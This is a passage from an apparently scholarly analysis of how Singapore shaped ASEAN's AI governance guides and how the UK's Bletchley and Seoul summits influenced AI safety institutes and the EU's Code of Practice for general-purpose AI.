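The leaders instead issued a statement on AI and prosperity. They promised help for small and medium-sized companies that want to adopt AI, a competition to find uses for it in government, and work on its energy use. They called for AI to be secure, responsible and trustworthy, but made no new commitments on testing advanced models and did not strengthen the Hiroshima code.

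American resistance may explain part of this, since the Trump administration had made clear in Paris that February that it disliked the international focus on AI safety. Yet the statement also closely matched what Solomon was saying at home in the month it was issued. A host that strongly wanted safety commitments would probably have had to accept weaker wording, as Canada did with its panel in 2018 and 2019, but there is little sign that Canada asked for such commitments in 2025.

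## Singapore and the ASEAN guide on AI governance

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework has a clear copy in an international text, the guide that ASEAN's ten members endorsed in February 2024, while Canada's Directive has none. The guide has the same four parts as the framework, described in almost exactly the same words. Singapore has less than one per cent of ASEAN's nearly 700 million people, so it could not have imposed its text on the other members. But it is the group's richest member, has more officials working on AI policy than most of its neighbours, and had a finished document to offer.

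### The four parts of the Model Framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) grew out of a June 2018 discussion paper. The PDPC is part of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the digital economy. Singapore launched the first edition at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019, when the EU's expert group had published only a draft and the OECD's experts were still meeting. A second edition followed a year later.

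PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is voluntary and applies to companies in any industry that use AI on a large scale. Its two principles are that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be human-centric. The PDPC proposed no new ethical principles, because many lists of them already existed, and concentrated on what managers should do.

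The part on internal governance covers who in a company is accountable for its AI. It recommends that management assign responsibilities, train staff and use existing risk controls where possible. Mastercard, one of the companies described in the 2020 edition, sends high-risk AI projects to a council of senior staff and lets low-risk ones go ahead without review.

The next part, on human involvement, is a method for deciding how much a person should control an AI system's decisions.

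Under operations management, companies should record where their data came from, check it for bias, and train and test a model on different data. The recruitment firm pymetrics applies a rule from American employment practice under which a model that selects 50 out of 100 men must also select at least 40 out of 100 equally qualified women. The PDPC accepts that no company can afford every safeguard for every feature. It treats explainability, robustness and regular tuning as basic, and suggests keeping costlier measures, such as outside audits, for the features that need them.

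The last part covers communication with customers and other stakeholders. Companies should disclose that they use AI, explain decisions in plain language and offer a way to complain. They should also consider letting people opt out or ask a human to review a decision that matters to them.

### How a company chooses the level of human control

The Model Framework offers three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the system only makes recommendations and a person decides. With a human over the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can take over. With a human out of the loop, the system acts alone. To choose between them, a company rates the probability and severity of harm from its system as low or high, which places the system in one of four boxes on a matrix.

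Grab, a Singaporean ride-hailing company, applied the matrix to the system that matches passengers with drivers, which was meant to improve matches and reduce cancelled trips. A bad match usually means a longer wait or a trip the driver didn't want, so severity is low. Probability matters less because even frequent bad matches do little damage. Grab then considered a factor outside the matrix, whether a person could do the work. The system makes more than 5,000 matches a minute, far too many for staff to check. Grab left humans out of the loop and keeps reviewing how well the model performs.

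If Grab used the same kind of system to suspend drivers suspected of fraud, a driver suspended by mistake would lose their livelihood, so severity would be high even if mistakes were rare. The PDPC did not assign an answer to the box for high severity and low probability. Grab could have a person approve every suspension, or let the system suspend drivers while staff watch for errors. The bank DBS chose the second approach for its money laundering checks, according to Computer Weekly.

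The method therefore leads a company to consider the right things in a sensible order, but two careful companies could reach different answers. Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, assigns points, and duties follow automatically once the score crosses set thresholds. A Singaporean company decides for itself what counts as harm and does not have to publish the result.

### What ASEAN took over

In its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, ASEAN (2024) gives companies advice under the same four headings:

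| Part | Kept from Singapore | Changed by ASEAN |
|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | Title and description; clear roles, training, ethics boards, regular review | Adds a warning that a central ethics board may be too much for small companies |
| Human involvement | Title and description; the matrix; the three options | Adds three levels of risk and a warning about staff who approve AI output out of habit |
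| Operations management | Title and description; origin and quality of data, explainability, robustness | Arranged by five stages of a system's life; six types of bias instead of two; energy use |
| Communication | Title and description; disclosure, complaints, human review, opting out | Adds advice on employees whose jobs change; drops cost as a reason to refuse an opt-out |

The ASEAN guide's descriptions of its four parts differ from Singapore's by two commas. ASEAN also copied a grammatical error from Singapore's text, "organisations in setting its risk appetite". Both texts use the same example of a good explanation, in which a rejected applicant is told they would have succeeded if "your average debt was 15% lower". The guide uses the headings from Singapore's 2020 edition, which had renamed two of the four, so its drafters must have worked from that edition. ASEAN acknowledges that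 it adapted its risk assessment template from a Singaporean self-assessment guide.

One of the changes made the method less clear. ASEAN calls a system high-risk if the severity "and/or" probability of harm is high, and minimal-risk if both are low. Three of the four combinations are therefore high-risk and the fourth is minimal-risk, which leaves none for ASEAN's medium level. Under a literal reading, a shopping site that often recommends the wrong snacks is a high-risk system that humans should control closely, although the PDPC used almost the same example to show when no human is needed.

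Other parts of the guide came from elsewhere. ASEAN replaced Singapore's two principles with seven, including familiar ones such as transparency, fairness and accountability. Another, "privacy and data governance", has the same name as a requirement in the EU's ethics guidelines, which the guide cites. The guide's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD experts' paper, including the steps by which a system perceives its environment and models it. An official from Singapore had been a member of that expert group, but Singapore's own framework defined AI differently, as technology that simulates human traits.

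Some of the wording that ASEAN took from Singapore originally came from the EU. In the foreword to the 2020 edition, the minister credits feedback from Singapore's participation in the EU and OECD expert groups. That edition added a passage on auditability, which says that an audit covers algorithms, data and design processes but need not expose business secrets. The EU guidelines of 2019 and the ASEAN guide both make the same points in nearly the same words. Anyone who compared only the Singapore and ASEAN texts would wrongly credit Singapore with the passage.

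### Drafter, host and chair

ASEAN wanted regional guidance on AI before Singapore began drafting it. In 2021, its members adopted a digital masterplan that called for a policy on AI governance and ethics, and in February 2023 their digital ministers agreed to produce a guide. That June, Potkin and Wongcha-um reported in *Southeast Asia to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code* that Singapore was leading the talks, citing three sources. Singapore also hosted and chaired the meeting where the ministers endorsed the guide on 2 February 2024.

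ASEAN credits the guide to all its members. According to IMDA's own account, *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, the agency led the work and consulted the other members, foreign governments and companies. IMDA has reason to stress its own part, but the press reports and the copied text both support its claim. Three of the guide's six case studies also come from Singapore, two of them from its government.

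The guide recommended setting up a working group on AI governance. ASEAN created one the following month, with IMDA as chair, and in January 2025 the ministers made it responsible for coordinating all of ASEAN's work on AI. Singapore had written an early text, supplied the drafters of the regional one, and chaired the meeting that approved it. Finland, by comparison, supplied the chair of an expert group but had little text of its own.

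ASEAN would probably still have produced a guide without Singapore, because the masterplan called for one. But it might well have been another short list of principles, modelled on the work of UNESCO, the OECD or the EU. It would almost certainly not have included the four parts, the matrix or the assessment template. For these features, the case meets all five tests for uploading, unlike the Finnish and Canadian cases.

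### Pressure from companies and the EU

During the drafting, EU officials toured Asia to persuade governments to follow the EU's approach, including duties to disclose AI-generated content and the use of copyrighted material. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* reported in October 2023 that ASEAN was taking a different approach. The confidential draft had no category of unacceptable risk, and officials from three ASEAN countries thought the EU had regulated too soon. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU wanted similar principles but not full harmonisation.

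ASEAN had sent the draft to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment. An IBM executive welcomed how closely it matched the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute. In *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, published after the endorsement, the US-ASEAN Business Council praised the guide's light touch as more pragmatic than the EU's law.

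Companies probably liked the ASEAN guide's light touch, but it is not clear that their lobbying produced it. There is no public record of their comments or of any passage that changed because of them. The light touch also predates the consultation. Singapore's text had been voluntary since 2019, and ASEAN has no power to make law in any case. LSE's *Southeast Asia Artificial Intelligence Governance Guide in Formation* (2024) presents the guide as an attempt to serve the region's development without siding with any great power. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, similarly explain that Singapore prefers soft law because a small importer of technology can avoid a clash with US, EU and Chinese rules by not writing hard rules of its own.

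The guide has no banned uses, penalties or supervisory body, and it does not cover military AI. ASEAN also left each country to decide how to deal with deepfakes and misinformation. Members' speech laws differ too much for a common rule. Thailand, for example, punishes criticism of its monarchy. Under the guide, companies should instead take local norms and values into account. That is reasonable advice for a shopping site, but a government that censors its critics could also use it.

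### The generative AI expansion

ASEAN's 2024 guide covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems that classify, predict or recommend. It has only a few pages on generative AI, with a list of six risks and a promise of further guidance. Those pages refer to a 2023 paper by IMDA and Aicadium, a Singaporean AI company, that has a similar list. The paper also included the difficulty of aligning AI with human values, which ASEAN left out.

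Singapore again had a text ready, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), which the AI Verify Foundation wrote with IMDA. It appeared as a draft in January 2024 and in final form that May. Its nine headings cover accountability, training data, responsible development and release, incident reporting, testing, protection against attacks, ways to show where content came from, research on safety and alignment, and uses of AI that benefit the public.

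ASEAN (2025) published its expanded guide the following January, with the same nine headings in the same order. Two governments might independently choose headings such as security or accountability, but they would be unlikely to arrive at the whole sequence. The working group that Singapore chairs had prepared the text.

The expansion brought incident reporting, alignment research and other subjects that matter for the most capable models into an ASEAN document. But ASEAN is cautious, and discusses the risks of highly advanced models as matters for future consideration because they are not yet widespread in the region. However, models can cause harm in countries that had no part in building them, even if governments that mostly buy their models from abroad may find it natural to wait.

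### From ASEAN to Brunei

A regional guide has little effect unless governments and companies use it. Brunei, with fewer than half a million people, is a useful test of the ASEAN guide's influence because it had little AI policy of its own. In 2025 its communications regulator published a voluntary national guide on AI governance and ethics. It is based on the ASEAN guide and its principles, which Singapore had done the most to shape.

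Brunei is also the easiest case because it has close ties with Singapore. The two currencies have been interchangeable at par since 1967, and Brunei's officials could have adapted Singapore's framework without ASEAN's help. The regional guide probably made doing so easier to justify, because a minister can present an ASEAN text as a shared commitment, whereas adopting a richer neighbour's text may look like dependence.

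In December 2025, Vietnam's parliament passed Southeast Asia's first general AI law. The law imposes binding duties that depend on a system's risk, and it bans a list of practices. This approach is closer to the EU's than to Singapore's, although Vietnam had endorsed the ASEAN guide less than two years earlier.

### AI Verify and technical standards

Outside its region, Singapore has relied more on software tools than on documents. IMDA launched AI Verify, a testing toolkit, in 2022. Companies run it on their own computers, so they do not have to hand over their models or data. The software tests a model for fairness, explainability and robustness. It tests fairness, for example, by comparing the model's results for different groups of people. For matters that software cannot measure, such as accountability, the company works through a list of process checks and records its evidence. AI Verify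 has no pass mark. In 2023 IMDA made the code public and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it further. The foundation's leading members include Google, IBM and Microsoft. A separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests large language models.

ASEAN's 2024 guide recommends AI Verify as a way to test for fairness and explain results, and the expanded guide includes Project Moonshot as a case study. NIST did not go as far, but in October 2023 it and IMDA published a table showing which parts of AI Verify correspond to which parts of NIST's framework. IMDA has also mapped the toolkit to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

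A company that has done the work for one framework can use a table mapping it to another to save effort on the second, which helps a small country whose companies sell abroad. The mapping to NIST's framework suggests that an American agency considered Singapore's toolkit worth comparing, but it does not show that any Singaporean idea became American policy. NIST had already finished its framework in January 2023, and the mapping changed nothing in it.

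Standards bodies can influence what companies do more directly. Each country has one vote in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, so Singapore's counts as much as China's, and national experts draft the texts in working groups. Allen and colleagues describe Singapore's technical committee on AI as active in several of these groups, and they think this has strengthened the country's voice in shaping norms. But they do not trace any clause of a published standard to a Singaporean proposal, so it remains unknown how much of Singapore's own thinking has entered the standards.

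### Small states, safety research and AI agents

Singapore founded the Forum of Small States at the United Nations in 1992, and more than a hundred countries now belong to it. In September 2024, Singapore and Rwanda launched the AI Playbook for Small States through the forum's digital branch. It collects members' experience with problems such as scarce talent, limited data and small budgets. Rwanda's partnership gave the project support outside Asia. No regional organisation seems to have turned the playbook into a text of its own, but it was hardly written for that, since it offers a choice of practices instead of one model to copy.

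The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities deals with the most capable models. It came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling systems after deployment through monitoring and intervention. These are meant to provide layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may still hold.

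Singapore acted mainly as a convener for the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It had no national doctrine on these questions to promote, and the participants started from the international AI safety report chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Singapore was an unusually convenient host because it is on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, and it also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. Individual researchers endorsed the priorities, but governments did not adopt them as policy, and nobody is required to fund the research.

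In January 2026, Singapore presented another framework at Davos, this one for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, often by using other software. Under its four parts, a company should limit an agent's tools and permissions before deployment; make named people accountable and require human approval at important points, such as before a payment; test and monitor the agent; and give users the information they need to use it responsibly.

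In 2019 a company could ask whether a human should approve a decision, but an agent may take hundreds of small steps, so the company now has to choose which ones to interrupt for human approval. Singapore was early again with its framework for agents, though no regional or international body seems to have adopted it yet. ASEAN's working group is the obvious candidate because it adopted both earlier frameworks within a few years.

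### Whether weak rules travel best

Sceptics argue that ten governments accepted Singapore's wording because it was voluntary and required little of them. In Börzel's account, governments resist common rules that would be expensive to adapt to. The ASEAN guide requires no new law or agency, so no member had a strong reason to oppose it, and companies had good reason to prefer it to the EU's AI Act.

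The evidence supports much of this argument. ASEAN's guide adopted almost all of Singapore's Model Framework, while the Dutch failed to secure either their quick scan or their enforceable duty of care in REACH, a binding law that would cost industry money. Nobody has shown that companies in Southeast Asia behave differently because of the guide, and Allen and colleagues doubt that voluntary rules will provide enough accountability as generative AI spreads. But the guide's voluntary status can't explain why ASEAN copied Singapore in particular, since the OECD and UNESCO texts were also voluntary. Singapore's advantage was that it had detailed practical advice and led the drafting.

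Defenders of soft law reply that a guide settles the vocabulary and categories that legislators later start from. This happened in Europe, where the AI Act drew on the ethics guidelines and the OECD's definition. Scholars quoted by Allen and colleagues expect something similar in Singapore, where regulators learn from companies first and might eventually turn the framework into rules.

So far this has not happened. Singapore still has no general AI law. The AI legislation it passed in October 2024 is a specific ban on deepfakes of election candidates and does not draw on the four parts of the Model Framework. Vietnam, the first ASEAN member with a general AI law, took its categories from other sources.

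The difference probably comes from who writes the later law. The Commission ordered the EU guidelines and then proposed the AI Act, so the same institution carried the text from one into the other. ASEAN cannot legislate, and each member can start from the EU's law, South Korea's or its own. Singapore's categories are therefore most likely to reach binding law in countries like Brunei, which have already based their national guidance on them and have few officials available to write something new.

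## The United Kingdom and the AI safety summits

The UK, like Singapore, has no general AI law but has tried to influence other countries. Singapore took a finished text to an existing regional organisation, whereas the UK had less written material to offer and held its own summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. That summit was the first in a series, with later ones in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

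Britain moved early mainly by setting up a research team. In a White Paper of March 2023, the government proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, guided by five general principles much like the OECD's. The following month it promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which hired researchers to study the most capable models. Few other governments had such a team when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit in June.

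### What hosting gave the UK

Hosting the summit let the UK government choose its subject. On 4 September, the government published five objectives with a clear focus on frontier AI, four of them about AI safety, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Earlier international texts had dealt mostly with matters such as fairness, privacy and transparency. The new subject suited Britain, which had the Taskforce and was home to Google DeepMind. In the last week of October, officials published a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI and a guide to good practice for its developers, which gave attendees British papers to discuss at the summit.

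The government also chose the guests, about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It invited China over the objections of some Conservative politicians, and China attended. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, welcomed this as a way to find a common language with Beijing. Only six of the EU's 27 members were on the list of countries: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Finland and Denmark, which had helped prepare the OECD principles, were not. A small state that belongs to the OECD has a permanent seat there, but it can attend a summit only if the host invites it.

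A summit's host normally writes the first draft of the declaration. The British government has published neither its draft nor other countries' comments, so outsiders can't tell which words it had to give up. But the final text fits what Britain wanted. Britain's objectives for the summit began with a shared understanding of the risks and a process for working on them together, and the agenda the countries agreed on also begins with a shared understanding of the risks. The declaration also recommends a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, a phrase from the title of the British White Paper. Its repeated references to existing international forums and to the needs of developing countries look more like additions by other countries.

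The summit's date put pressure on companies and other governments. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, published their safety policies on 27 October at the British government's request. On 30 October the G7 released its code of conduct, and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. On 1 November Vice-President Kamala Harris announced an American AI safety institute in a speech in London. Sunak had promised a British one the week before, but launched it the day after Harris's speech. The G7 and the White House had been working on their texts for months, so the summit probably affected their timing more than their content.

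### What 28 countries and the EU agreed

On the first day, 28 countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose AI models, and some narrower systems, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. They said the main risks came from deliberate misuse and problems of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

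They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies in response, while recognising that their approaches might differ. They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They said developers had a particularly strong responsibility to test their systems. The agreement did not require countries to pass laws or companies to test their systems.

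On the second day, a smaller group without China went further. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records an agreement between ten countries, the EU and leading developers to work together on testing new models before and after release. Each government would ensure outside testing of models developed in its own country and share the results, where this was safe, with countries where people would use the model. This arrangement favours states with frontier developers. Singapore was the only small state in the group, and other small states would have to rely on what larger states chose to tell them.

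Participants also left some ideas for later meetings. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Some suggested requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, at least above certain capability thresholds, or having governments test models during training. The summits have not turned any of these ideas into binding rules, although the EU later acted on some of them.

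### The institutes and their network

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and researches better ways to test them. By late 2025 seven other countries had set up institutes: the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa counts the institute model as a major British contribution and considers the British institute the only well-resourced one.

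Other governments copied the British idea loosely. The American institute was part of NIST, the US standards institute, and was supposed to turn NIST's risk framework into practical tests and guidance. The British institute was closer to a research laboratory inside government. Neither could stop the release of an AI model. The Americans announced their institute first, so they must have been planning it before Britain launched its own, though they had known about the Taskforce for months.

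Getting access to the models took longer than the Bletchley announcements implied. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to early testing had not yet given the institute pre-release access. OpenAI and Anthropic later let the British and American institutes test several models before public release, but access still depends on the companies' consent.

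Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The same ten countries and the EU that had backed testing at Bletchley signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. When the network first met, in San Francisco that November, Kenya had joined, but Germany and Italy were not members. In joint exercises, several member institutes test the same models and compare methods, but the network has not set a common standard that a model must meet before release.

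The United States stayed out of the second and third joint exercises. It also joined the UK in proposing to rename the network, but Rachovitsa reports that the other members refused. In December 2025 they accepted a new name that dropped the word "safety", the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the network's coordinator.

### The scientific report and the Seoul commitments

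At Bletchley the countries also supported a report on the state of the science, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit. The first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025. About 100 experts wrote it, with advice from a panel named by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, and the British science ministry supplied the staff. A second full edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the summit in India.

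The experts assess evidence and do not recommend policies. They sorted the risks into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and manipulation; malfunctions, including bias and loss of control; and systemic risks, such as job losses, environmental damage and dependence on a few suppliers. Governments don't approve the text, though they do approve the climate panel's summaries. This lets the experts write more freely but also makes the findings easier for a government to ignore.

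The Seoul summit's other main result was a set of promises by 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including Zhipu from China. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, assess risks throughout a model's life, and set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

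The companies set the thresholds themselves. They may change their approach if they publicly explain why, and they need only describe how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing the risks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds, for example for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. However, the Paris summit ended without any shared thresholds.

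More companies had joined the commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's website. By the end of that year, METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published frontier safety policies. Most of the best-known developers had therefore kept the promise to publish, while several other signatories had not. It is much harder to check whether the companies would also keep the promise to stop, because outsiders rarely see the decisions made before a release.

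### A phrase from Bletchley in the AI Act

The summits had some influence on EU law even before Seoul. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, five weeks after Bletchley, and finished the wording early the next year. One recital lists risks that "international approaches" have identified in general-purpose AI models. The list begins with intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", in the same words and order as the Bletchley Declaration.

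The declaration is an obvious route for the phrase into the recital, because the EU and six of its members had signed it. It is less certain that a British official came up with the phrase, but it is likely, because British briefing papers had divided the risks into misuse and loss of control in September. Most of the recital's list, however, follows the G7 code, including an odd warning about a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". The G7 code, in turn, drew on the American companies' commitments to the White House. The UK therefore probably contributed one phrase to a list whose other items are mostly American in origin.

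### How much of the EU code came from Seoul

The strongest claim that Britain uploaded its approach concerns the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. The code sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers the extra duties for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted the code as a way to show compliance. Companies that choose another way can expect more questions.

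The safety and security chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, resembles the Seoul commitments in several important respects:

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Published safety framework | Safety and Security Framework, sent unredacted to the Commission's AI Office |
| Thresholds | Levels at which severe risks become intolerable unless reduced | Measurable tiers of risk, with a safety margin |
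| Who sets them | The company | The company |
| If risks are too high | Do not develop or deploy | Do not proceed; withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary |
| Outside testing | Consider the results "as appropriate" | Required, with exceptions |
| Reporting | Public, except for sensitive details | Detailed report to the AI Office, normally by the time of release |
| Penalty | None | Fines possible if the company breaches the AI Act |

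The first draft of the EU's code of practice shows a closer link to the Seoul commitments than the final text does. The Seoul companies had promised to define when risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) called for a tier at which risk "would be considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced "intolerable" with "unacceptable", and the final version refers to whether risks are "acceptable".

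The drafters also had a legal reason to consider the Seoul commitments, because the AI Act requires the code to take international approaches into account. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, finds that the code builds directly on a consensus formed by the Seoul commitments, the G7 code, and British and American guidance. According to Prović, the EU mainly added detail and legal weight. Prović works for the AI Office, which knows how the code came about but also has an interest in presenting it as mainstream.

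American texts are a weaker alternative explanation here than they were for the recital. The Seoul commitments open by repeating all eight subjects of the White House commitments in nearly the same order, but the thresholds were new. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) found nothing equivalent in the White House commitments or the G7 code, although it judged both to be more specific than the Seoul text on other subjects. The G7 code, published two days before Bletchley, therefore can't explain this part of the EU code.

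In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to rising capabilities and included a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The British government called this approach "responsible capability scaling" and listed it first among the recommended practices in its October 2023 guide for developers. OpenAI published its own policy in December, and Google DeepMind followed a few days before the Seoul summit. The idea thus went from companies to the British guide, then to Seoul and then to Brussels, though the EU drafters also knew the companies' policies well and could have taken it directly from them.

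Without Seoul, the code would probably still have had frameworks and thresholds, but the UK and South Korea built broad agreement on them. In early 2024 a few leading laboratories used thresholds, and by the time the EU drafters began work in October, 16 companies had promised to use them. A company that had signed in Seoul would have found it awkward to object to the same idea in Brussels. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists eight of those 16 as signatories of the whole code, and a ninth, Elon Musk's xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and Zhipu signed in Seoul but are not on the EU list, which includes no Chinese companies.

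The drafters used the scientific report mainly to choose which risks every company must assess. In the second draft, they considered whether leading international documents sufficiently recognised a risk. Their examples of such documents included the report's interim version and the G7 code, but not the Seoul commitments. The required risks changed from draft to draft. The first version had six, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final version has four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The drafters moved discrimination to a longer list of examples that companies must consider when looking for further risks.

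The final four fit the concerns of the Bletchley Declaration better than the first six did, and they overlap with two of the report's categories, malicious use and malfunctions. They include little from its third category, systemic risks, even though the AI Act calls everything the chapter covers "systemic risk". The report's experts used the term for broader effects on the economy and society, while the drafters followed the Act, which uses it for large-scale harm that stems from a model's most advanced capabilities.

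### Bengio and the other drafters

Bengio chaired both the report and one of the groups that wrote the code, the working group on technical ways to reduce risk. The AI Office appointed him in September 2024, between the interim report and the first full edition, so he held both positions for most of the drafting. The group's two vice-chairs were Daniel Privitera, the report's lead writer, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had co-founded the British institute while advising the UK's science minister.

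The link goes beyond Bengio's group. Nine people wrote the safety and security chapter, and five of them had worked for the British government or on the report it commissioned, according to the European Commission's biographies (2024). Besides Bengio, Privitera and Rajkumar, they were Alexander Zacherl, who helped build the institute's technical team, and Markus Anderljung, who had been seconded to the Cabinet Office. The Commission listed none of the nine as British. After leaving the EU in 2020, Britain could no longer lend it national experts in the usual way, but three of the nine had worked for the British government.

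The most likely reason is that very few people in 2024 had experience testing frontier models for a government, and Britain had hired many of them. When the EU needed such people, it found several who had worked in London. Scarce expertise had helped the Dutch in the same way with chemicals law. Nothing suggests that the British government sent the people the EU recruited or told them what to write, and the AI Office chose them partly for their independence.

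Bengio is an unusual dual-hatted expert because he is Canadian, did one job for the UK and the other for the EU, and did not have to promote a national policy in either. He did have strong views of his own, and had warned publicly since 2023 that people could lose control of advanced AI. Loss of control stayed on the code's list of required risks through every draft, though the second called it "loss of human oversight". It would probably have been in the code without Bengio, because a different working group, chaired by the Austrian researcher Matthias Samwald, was responsible for the list, and the subject was already in the Bletchley Declaration and the AI Act.

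His double role may have mattered more for trust. Drafters can use a scientific report with more confidence when its chair is in the room, and the two groups of experts had little need to argue over terms. His dual role also narrowed the range of views. If the same people assess the evidence and then write the rules, they are less likely to catch a mistake in the assessment during drafting.

British institutions also influenced the code. It requires companies to take account of risk information from bodies "such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes", provided the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs urged the Commission to recruit as the British institute does, with its own headhunters, trips to California, higher pay and faster decisions. They also wanted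 the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

The code has weaknesses that did not come from Seoul. The drafters assumed that the safety chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. The AI Act presumes that a model is in the category the chapter covers if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Prović estimated in July 2025 that about 33 models had already passed that threshold. The Commission's power to enforce the rules was due to start only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

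### How the host lost control

Britain set the agenda at Bletchley and shared that role in Seoul, but France set it for the Paris summit in February 2025. France called the meeting the AI Action Summit, invited India to co-chair it, and gave most of the programme to investment, jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. Safety became one topic among several. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the UK and the United States refused to sign.

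The British government said it had refused to sign because the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. This was a fair description of the text, and a government that still cared most about frontier risks could have said the same. Rachovitsa instead interprets the refusal as part of a turn towards American priorities. Vice-President JD Vance made those priorities clear when he told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

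Later events partly support Rachovitsa's reading. Three days after the summit, the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name in June. Britain had also promised a law on the most powerful models after Labour won the July 2024 election, but it repeatedly postponed the bill. By then Britain, which had started the summits, was less committed to their original language than several of its former guests. The head of South Korea's institute responded that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

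Rachovitsa goes too far, however, in arguing that the British institute now works only on security against malicious actors. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund, with partners including Canada's institute, for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). It still tests new models from the leading American developers and studies whether people can keep control of them. The change of name seems to have reduced the institute's work on bias and fairness more than its work on the extreme risks discussed at Bletchley.

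Like earlier hosts, India used the summit format for its own purposes, and it moved the series further from its original focus on safety. The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, concentrated on development, access to computing power, and uses of AI in areas such as farming and health. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the final declaration, this time including the UK, the United States and China. Companies again made voluntary commitments, but these concerned data on how people use AI and tests in more languages.

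Switzerland, which has about nine million people and belongs to neither the EU nor the G7, plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and it will be the first small state to have the host's powers over this series. The guest list is much longer than it was when Britain held the first summit, and guests now expect the summit to cover almost everything to do with AI.

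### Empty words or lasting institutions

Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts wrote to Sunak calling the Bletchley meeting a missed opportunity. They complained that the government had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI and was concentrating on remote risks, with the help of the companies that built the systems. Participants raised similar concerns at the summit, and the chair's summary records disagreement over which risks should come first.

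Others objected that nothing agreed there was binding. The delay in giving the institute access to models and the failure to produce shared thresholds support this objection. CSIS argued that Britain's interests were too close to America's for it to act as an independent broker for long, and the events of 2025 largely confirmed this.

Defenders usually point to what the summits left behind. Brookings called the institutes the most concrete result so far, but it considered the process fragile and thought its success would depend on keeping the focus on safety. The summits lost that focus within months of that warning, but the institutes, the network and the scientific report survived. They had staff, budgets and regular work, so they did not depend on the next host's agenda.

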